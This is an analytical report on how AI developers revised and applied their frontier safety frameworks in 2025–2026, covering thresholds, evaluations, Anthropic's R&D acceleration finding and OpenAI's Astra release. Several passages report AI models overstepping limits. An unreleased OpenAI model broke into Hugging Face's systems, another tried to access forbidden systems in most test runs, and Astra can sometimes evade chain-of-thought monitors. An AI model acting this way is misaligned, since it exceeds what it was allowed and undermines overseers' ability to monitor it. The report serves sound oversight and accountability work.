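| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Mixed: less help counts, but so do less destructive weapons | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Looser on research, mixed on reporting | Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |

Three of the eight revisions took effect in the same month as the release beside them, and version 3.3 came two weeks before one. This timing alone does not show motive. If a company released a major model every eight weeks, a quarter of all dates would fall in the two weeks before a release, so a few revisions would land there by chance. Releases can also prompt revisions for an innocent reason, because staff have to apply the policy to each new model, and that is when they are most likely to discover that a phrase is ambiguous or a test is out of date. But a release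 is also when the company has the most to lose from a strict threshold, so the dates fit either explanation.

Internal records would be better evidence. If somebody at Anthropic proposed the July 2026 wording before anyone had estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, it would be hard to argue that the estimate prompted the change. A later proposal would strengthen the suspicion that it did, though the estimate might have exposed a flaw in the old definition.

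According to thezvi, a company should sometimes keep to a threshold even if it has good motives for changing it. He accepts that developers must be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants the standard for relaxing a rule to be much higher when a decision is pending. He also thinks a developer should be willing to make some real sacrifices to keep to a threshold it now considers mistaken, because otherwise its promise binds it only while it agrees with the rule.

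## How has Anthropic judged whether its models are below those thresholds?

Until November 2026, Anthropic had not found that any of its models had reached its threshold for automated research. Over eighteen months, it based that judgment first on tests, then largely on a staff survey once its models could pass the tests, and then on measurements of how fast its models were improving. It started more cautiously with biological weapons, applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it knew whether the model needed them.

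### When a model passes every test

A test can rule out an ability only while models still fail it. Suppose Larch wants to know whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and has 20 programming tasks that would each take a researcher a day. The first model completes 6 of them, so Larch can reasonably conclude that it couldn't do the job. The next model completes all 20. Larch can no longer conclude that the model couldn't do the job, but the test doesn't show that it could, because a researcher also has to choose problems and notice, over months, that a project is going wrong. Researchers call a test like this saturated. Larch can then treat the model as if it had reached the threshold until somebody writes harder tests, or it can rule out the ability on softer evidence.

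Anthropic has mostly relied on softer evidence. It had internal evidence that Opus 4 was below what METR (2025) calls Anthropic's ASL-4 autonomy threshold, which is apparently another name for the lower research threshold. METR saw that evidence while reviewing another Anthropic report later in 2025, but the public did not. By the time of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic was warning in its system cards, the testing and safety reports it publishes with its models, that it could no longer say with much confidence that the models were below the threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below it, but admitted that this required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

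As a precaution, Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk on the same day as the admission. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covers the model's alignment and whether the model could have undermined Anthropic's checks on it. Crossing the threshold would have required much of the same work, so ruling it out probably made less practical difference than it might seem. But Anthropic had promised the report separately, and the threshold's own requirement never came into force. Two weeks later, the company removed that threshold from its policy.

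### A survey of 16 employees

In its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated by then. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

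METR did not think this evidence adequately supported the conclusion. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The miscount mattered less than the other problems. Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random from a large staff, and all of them had said that the model could not do a junior researcher's job. If a share p of the whole staff disagreed, the chance of picking 16 people who all said no would be (1 − p)¹⁶. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 17 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not confidently rule out that 17 per cent of staff disagreed. With 15 answers, the figure is about 18 per cent. A bigger survey would reduce this uncertainty,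 but it would still measure only what employees believe, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that emerged only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. This absence is fairly good evidence, since anyone who had automated a whole field would have had strong reasons to announce it. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

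Anthropic responded by revising the report. METR published two versions of its review, one of the text it first received and one that took account of the planned changes. It expected Anthropic to include those changes in the public report, and it advised readers to use the original review. METR also recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and measures that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

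### Pressure to find that an ability is missing

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, has described "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He does not think the pressure led to any unreasonable calls.

His account of the pressure is credible because it is awkward for his employer, although it also helped his case for a more flexible policy. His assurance about the results is less convincing, because he works with the people who made these judgements and was one of the four main writers of an earlier assessment, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's reviews give his assurance some independent support, since METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk from Opus 4.6, though it criticized Anthropic's argument.

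But pressure can distort a series of judgements even if each one is reasonable. If the evidence about each model allows two sensible readings, and staff always choose the one that suits the company, a reviewer who looks at a single decision will find nothing wrong with it. To detect the pattern, a reviewer would have to compare many decisions and see how often staff resolved the doubtful ones against the company's interests.

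### Harder tests and outside testers

METR ran into the same problem with saturated tests. In June 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had completed. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on. METR couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities from these results.

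METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. The judgement did not settle how much the model could speed up research that people were still directing. METR had criticized the February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility of such a speedup.

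The outside assessment of the next model, Mythos 5.1, depended even more on Anthropic. METR (2026) relied mainly on scores Anthropic provided for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

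Anthropic's internal measures weren't precise enough to settle the matter either. thezvi quotes scores for how well Anthropic's models could substitute for researchers: 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for an unreleased model called Model 2. Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although it had generally done better on METR's tasks. The measure may capture a different skill, or its scores may vary by several points for no important reason. If they do vary that much, the measure could not reliably show which side of a threshold a model was on when the model was close to it.

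### An estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2

With its clearest tests saturated, Anthropic turned to the speed of progress, which its new research threshold also covers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this rating as unchanged but held with noticeably less conviction. But according to METR, the February conclusion had been "very low", so the rating may have risen.

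METR also received a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less sure, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) by Markus Brinsa, a technology executive. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

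METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

A result this close shows the value of a safety margin like Larch's. If Anthropic had added a margin M to this indicator, the test would have been

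1.97 + M < 2,

and any margin of 0.03 or more would have put the company at or over the limit. Anthropic's policy has had no fixed margin since version 2.0. The uncertainty was also far greater than 0.03. METR later gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for a similar estimate. If the July figure was equally uncertain, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true value exceeded 2 was a little under half.

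Anthropic's decision that it had not reached the threshold was defensible. It believed its estimate was probably too high, which would make it less likely that the threshold had been reached. Doubled progress also counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come from other causes, although it thought its models had been a key factor in keeping up the pace since then. Still, the public could not tell from the report how close the decision had been.

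### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to its internal data. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and measurements from training, and could question the researchers who understood them. It did not use the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

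METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists this finding alongside earlier estimates. The estimates in the table don't all use the same method or period, so the differences between them don't form a trend.

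| Where the estimate appeared | Speed of progress compared with an earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 times |
| One indicator in the private report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for a Claude Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |

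METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at the public models can argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make it look like a lasting acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

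The day after the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was a personal opinion, based on METR's public report and the wording of Anthropic's policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

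Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it revised its position in the prospectus it had to file with the American securities regulator. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

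Anthropic based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling of progress that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Measurements of progress always lag behind the research, so a company that waits for them may act too late.

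This decision is important evidence against the idea that Anthropic's estimates always drift in its favour. The company could have cited its finding about Mythos 5.2 and waited. But it was also under unusual scrutiny, because METR had published its assessment five days earlier and companies can face legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus. So the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if only its own policy had applied.

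Outsiders know little about the basis for the decision. Anthropic's filing did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could not publicly discuss some material, including Anthropic's forecasts. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The practical consequences are also unclear. Anthropic's policy for this stage includes plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems. In the filing, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Although Anthropic has met the threshold, its promises to delay apply to models that have reached it. The company says Mythos 5.2 has not, and it has not identified a released model that has.

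### Biological safeguards and an eleven-month gap

In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had reached its biological weapons threshold, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. It had a similar doubt about Opus 4.6 and automated research, but judged the model to be below that threshold.

Anthropic was cautious again in June 2026, according to an article on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish their own writing. It judged that Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and put protections in place for both anyway. The article argues that when tests are inconclusive, developers will tend to decide that a model is below a threshold. It recommends intermediate warning levels that would call for some precautions before a developer is certain. The lower research threshold that Anthropic removed in February had served a similar purpose.

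The precaution of May 2025 had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from the August Risk Report, that the biological filters did not run on any contractor traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic pays these contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of conversations that should have raised an alarm.

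Anthropic did not vet these people itself, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by its known-weapons threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. A job in red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave, would have been enough.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed during those months. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

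- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from elsewhere.

Staff read every conversation in the last group and 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming exercises. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

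That conclusion may well be right, but the check was weakest for the red-teaming conversations, where an attacker would have been hardest to spot because red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions. If 34 of those 378 conversations had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job for a company of Anthropic's size.

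Anthropic then retroactively raised its February rating of this biological risk from very low to low. The February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In at least one other incident on the same platforms, a few contractors had used a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran there without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

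The correction is evidence against one-way drift, since Anthropic disclosed an error that made its earlier report look worse. It also shows how much a rating depends on what the assessors think to include. In February, they could reach "very low" without skewing any estimate, because they had left out the place where the safeguards were missing.

### Significant help that doesn't meet the threshold

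Anthropic's finding on novel weapons in the August report is harder to interpret. According to The Next Web's paraphrase, its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers but do not meet the threshold. Significant help was part of the test that Anthropic replaced in May 2026, so a model may have met that part of the old test and still be below the new threshold.

The models would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic wrote only that they "may" give such help, and the old wording set a stricter condition on how destructive the weapons had to be. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to apply the old test to its current models and publish the result. Anthropic reportedly decided to give Mythos 5 protections for both weapons thresholds, which limits how much the rewording could have changed in practice, at least for that model. thezvi expects developers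 to modify thresholds that their models cross without causing harm. This may be such a case, but the evidence is too weak to say so confidently.

### Raising the rating for misalignment

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from a model acting on its own against human wishes, from very low to low. It cited incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities. Bowman and colleagues had put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" in the pilot report of October 2025, and Anthropic had again rated this kind of risk as very low in February 2026.

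Anthropic raised the rating from very low to low even though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The incidents had made it less certain, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason to raise the rating. Senior people had argued on both sides. But the policy attaches no automatic safeguard or delay to this change, so it burdened Anthropic much less than finding that a model had crossed a threshold with real consequences.

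The public learned about the internal disagreement from a review written by a copy of Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. The review also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a more general description.

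Anthropic called these criticisms fair and published them, but it did not take the extra time to address the first two in more detail. A model is not an independent reviewer of its maker's assessment of it, as the review acknowledged. METR's evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues, were more independent, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not search the company's messages for what it had left out.

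## How have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI revised their frameworks?

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, more often than its main competitors. According to *Silent Revision*, OpenAI and Meta had each published two versions of their frameworks by September 2026, Google DeepMind four and xAI five. OpenAI's framework faced the hardest test so far in August 2026, when the company found that a model it was preparing to release might have reached the level at which the framework called for a halt to development.

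### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, which it called a beta, dates from December 2023 and rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category of risk. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical because the company found that the lower ratings did not affect its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts this but argues that the four ratings gave people a scale for comparing models.

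OpenAI also shortened the list of dangers that have thresholds. It split up its "model autonomy" category, keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked category with thresholds. It moved a model's ability to copy itself or act alone for long periods to new "research categories", which have no thresholds. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, reasoning that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting and that the necessary materials are very hard to get.

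OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 of its framework. It decided that persuasion could not cause severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It would rely instead on other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The beta had a Critical level for models that could create content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action, and no threshold in version 2 covers such a model.

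Other parts of version 2 were stricter. A model that reaches High for cyber capability now needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much better than the beta's single sentence on the subject. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently reducing risk. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

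The changelog has twelve items but omits at least two changes. In the beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its releases, so that outsiders could test them more deeply. Under version 2, outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testing is "available and feasible".

The other missing change concerns models that OpenAI makes from existing ones by fine-tuning them (training them further for some purpose), distilling them (teaching a smaller model to imitate them) or compressing them. If the original was below High, a footnote says the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. Developers produce many such variants, and testing every one in full would waste effort. But suppose Larch has a model that produces a gap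 of 8 points in its trial with novices, against a threshold of 10. Larch fine-tunes the model three times in succession, and each round adds a point. No single increase looks significant, but the last variant produces a gap of 11 points, which is over the threshold.

OpenAI's footnote offers some protection against this. It covers variants of a model that OpenAI has "previously determined" to be below the threshold, so on a strict reading an untested variant can't be the starting point for another exemption. OpenAI must also test updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, though it may be hard to notice a gain without testing for it.

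OpenAI announced a new clause under which it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The clause sets strict conditions, including that OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly. Under another passage, which has no such conditions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether the safeguards for a release are good enough. That baseline includes rivals' models and how well they are protected, so a rival's weak safeguards could affect OpenAI's decision without any public notice.

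Rivals have less influence on OpenAI's thresholds. The High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and the High threshold for AI research measures a model against OpenAI's researchers in 2024. Another company's release therefore can't make OpenAI's next model look less dangerous by either measure.

### What the framework required at Critical

A model is Critical for cyber capability if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that use them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

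For such a model, version 2 instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". Version 2 does not contain that standard, and its appendix describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This was a forecast, not a promise, but it implied that the company would take the sensible course of settling the standard before building the model.

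Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, arrived before the company updated its Preparedness Framework. In a companion document from May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how it meets the new Californian and European rules and kept the framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

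OpenAI was still using the old definition two weeks later. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, repeats version 2's two conditions for Critical and mentions no new version. OpenAI therefore judged Astra by a threshold it had written at least sixteen months earlier, when it had no model near that level.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
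| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI later gave the same rating to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how strictly one reads "specified". On a strict reading, the company should have stopped all development of Astra in early August and resumed only after setting out a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that failed the new controls, and smaller-scale work continued.

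On a looser reading, the duty to halt lasted only until OpenAI had decided what safeguards it wanted, and it published a list of stricter controls on the day it announced the finding. OpenAI could also point out that on 7 August it knew only that Astra might be Critical. Both readings fit the text, but the looser one makes the duty to halt very weak, because a company can write a list of controls in a few hours. The limit would then depend almost entirely on the framework's separate requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

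OpenAI also wrote the new standard, judged that Astra met it and released the model within 27 days of the first announcement, a sequence that fixing limits in advance was supposed to prevent.

All the same, OpenAI accepted delays and extra computing. On 18 August a significant number of research jobs involving Astra were still on hold until they met the new security requirements. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety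 standoff* (2026).

It is harder to say how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI connects the two-week pause to an incident before the finding about Astra, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI might well have paused the same training even if it had never published a framework. The threshold more clearly explains the extra protection of Astra's weights, the monitoring of everything Astra did with tools, and the suspension of Astra work that fell short. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate the delay, but it was probably weeks. A delay of months would have been much stronger evidence that the framework can hold back an important model.

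### An unwelcome estimate that survived a second look

OpenAI's handling of the cyber tests is good evidence that developers' estimates don't always drift in their favour. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company suspected that the score was too high because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used it to break in.

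OpenAI could have stopped after finding a genuine error in the first result, but it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI reached the unwelcome conclusion despite the error in the first result.

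In the same assessment, OpenAI replaced some of its tests for Critical biological ability. A developer can get past a limit by replacing a test, without changing the limit's wording, so the table compares the scores. Where OpenAI reported two scores for Astra, the table gives the better one.

| Test | Status | Level that would suggest Critical | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell | Kept | 0.600 | 0.528 |
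| Effects of mutations on a protein | New | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | New | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus and its host (lower is better) | New | 9.40 | 12.58 |
| Protein binding | Retired | 30% | 0% |
| DNA design | Retired | 90% | 11% |

Astra fell short on both the old and new tests, so the switch did not change the result. OpenAI also had decent reasons to switch. Some early versions of the model had worked out part of the answer to the protein-binding test from the name of a setting, and the DNA test measured agreement with another computer model rather than with laboratory results. But OpenAI calls the new levels preliminary and expects to change them. A change would matter much more once a model scores close to a level, as Astra already does on the test that OpenAI kept.

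### Were the safeguards sufficient?

Version 2 doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" with a number, so outsiders have to judge from the evidence OpenAI chose to publish. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be

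1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and most people don't have a collection of OpenAI's hardest test prompts. The calculation also leaves out the filters and account bans that OpenAI adds to the model's own refusals, and the company at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Still, the calculation shows that the case for release depended heavily on these other safeguards.

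One of the layers had become weaker. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor did and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers ask it to. But Astra also seemed better behaved. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

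OpenAI was open about these weaknesses, and its decision to release may have been right, but nobody could use the framework to check whether it was. If the standard for Critical safeguards had existed in 2025, outsiders could have compared Astra's protections with it point by point.

OpenAI was still writing down its standards after the release. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any major training run of this kind, and said "we're working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage, from isolating models during research to monitoring them after release. These practices go further than version 2 in several respects. Whether a rewritten framework represents drift will depend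 mainly on whether it would still rate Astra as Critical and still contain an instruction to halt.

### Google DeepMind and the missing "2x"

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The September revision, version 3.0, rewrote the lower of its thresholds for AI research. Previously, a model reached this threshold if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, progress has to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The same revision limited the threshold to models that have already been used to speed up AI development. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

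The figure of 2x was only an example, so the old text did not strictly commit Google DeepMind to it, but it indicated roughly what "substantially" meant. The dates mattered too, because without them "historical rates" could refer to any past period, including years when progress had already sped up. Suppose AI progress ran at a steady pace from 2020 to 2024, was 1.5 times as fast in 2025 and 2026, and reached double the original pace in 2027. Progress in 2027 would be twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024, 1.75 times as fast as the average of the previous seven years, and only 1.33 times as fast as in the previous two years.

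One argument for dropping the number is that such measurements are imprecise, as Anthropic found when it struggled to decide whether its own progress had doubled. A precise threshold can therefore give a false impression of rigour. OpenAI still uses a number in its Critical threshold for AI research, which includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. That is a much higher bar than 2x, but its 2024 baseline is fixed.

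Version 3.0 also loosened commitments around the thresholds. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough) by having people try to defeat the safeguards. Now it says it "may" do so if it thinks this is necessary. The framework also no longer names the three internal councils that oversaw decisions, and refers instead to an "appropriate governance function".

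Google DeepMind's clause on marginal risk also first appeared in version 3.0. It makes competitors' behaviour an ordinary part of a release decision, whereas OpenAI's clause is about lowering safeguards and requires the company to tell the public.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, mostly tightened the framework. *Silent Revision* counts ten commitments that became stronger, six that became weaker and eleven new ones. We can't tell from these counts whether the ten matter more than the six, but they do show that revisions don't always loosen frameworks. The company's own list of changes clearly described eight of the ten commitments that became stronger and none of the six that became weaker.

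### Meta's new consequence and its replaced file

In April 2026, Meta issued version 2 of its framework, which replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models with a high risk rating.

The full wording of the two versions is closer than the labels suggest. Under version 1.1, Meta already had to reduce the risk of a high-risk model to moderate, and presumably could then release it. Version 2 forbids release unless Meta has "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations will withstand deliberate attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This new demand for evidence makes the rule stricter in one respect. But version 2 drops the earlier default, under which a manager who wanted to release a high-risk model had to get past a rule that forbade it. Now the manager has to show that the mitigations work. The difference would matter most for a model whose weights Meta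 intended to publish.

Meta had made an earlier change without changing the version number. It published version 1.1 in February 2025 and replaced the file on 28 March. In the new file, the framework no longer applied to models that match the most capable ones available, only to models that exceed them. The trigger for withholding a model now referred to a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". Developers replaced several other files in the same way, mostly to correct spelling or formatting, and *Silent Revision* found no material changes in those.

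The change of scope has the same effect as a clause about competitors. If Meta finished a dangerous model in June, the framework would cover it unless a rival had released an equally capable model in May. In that case Meta's model would only match the rival's, so the framework would not apply, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Someone who had saved the February file would have expected the framework to apply in both cases, and could not have learned of the change from the version number.

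### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had one of the few numerical limits in any framework. In its version of December 2025, it would deploy a system only if the system's rate of dishonesty was "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie when somebody puts them under pressure to. It planned to add limits based on other tests. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general rule. xAI now applies acceptance criteria to each risk it has identified, "incorporating a margin of security", and decides whether that risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

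The old limit was weak. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the test's cases would have passed, and lying in a test is only loosely connected to the danger of losing control of an AI system. The new rule covers more risks and adds a safety margin. But anyone with access to the model could run MASK to check whether xAI had met the old limit, while nobody outside the company can check whether it has met a rule that risks must be acceptable. xAI could have kept that outside check by retaining the numerical limit as a minimum requirement and adding the broader criteria.

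xAI had removed another outside check in August 2025, when it replaced a commitment to have external testers attack its safeguards. It published no changelog or announcement explaining any of its four revisions, so there is no stated reason to assess.

### Which part moved

The table shows where each change fell. The row for Astra concerns OpenAI's application of its framework, since the text stayed the same.

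| Developer | Threshold | Estimate | Safeguards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No thresholds for persuasion or nuclear weapons | Less testing of variants, and outside testing at its discretion | May fall if a rival's are weak | Halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI, Astra, 2026 | Unchanged | Went against the company | New ones, written after the finding | Partial pause, then release |
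| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Lost "2x" and its dates | Updates to safety cases became optional | No change described here | Marginal risk can count in favour of release |
| Meta, March 2025 | Covers fewer models | No change described here | No change described here | New trigger for withholding a model |
| Meta, April 2026 | No change described here | No change described here | Need stronger evidence that they work | "Deploy with mitigations" |
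| xAI, June 2026 | Number replaced by a judgement | No change described here | No change described here | No change described here |

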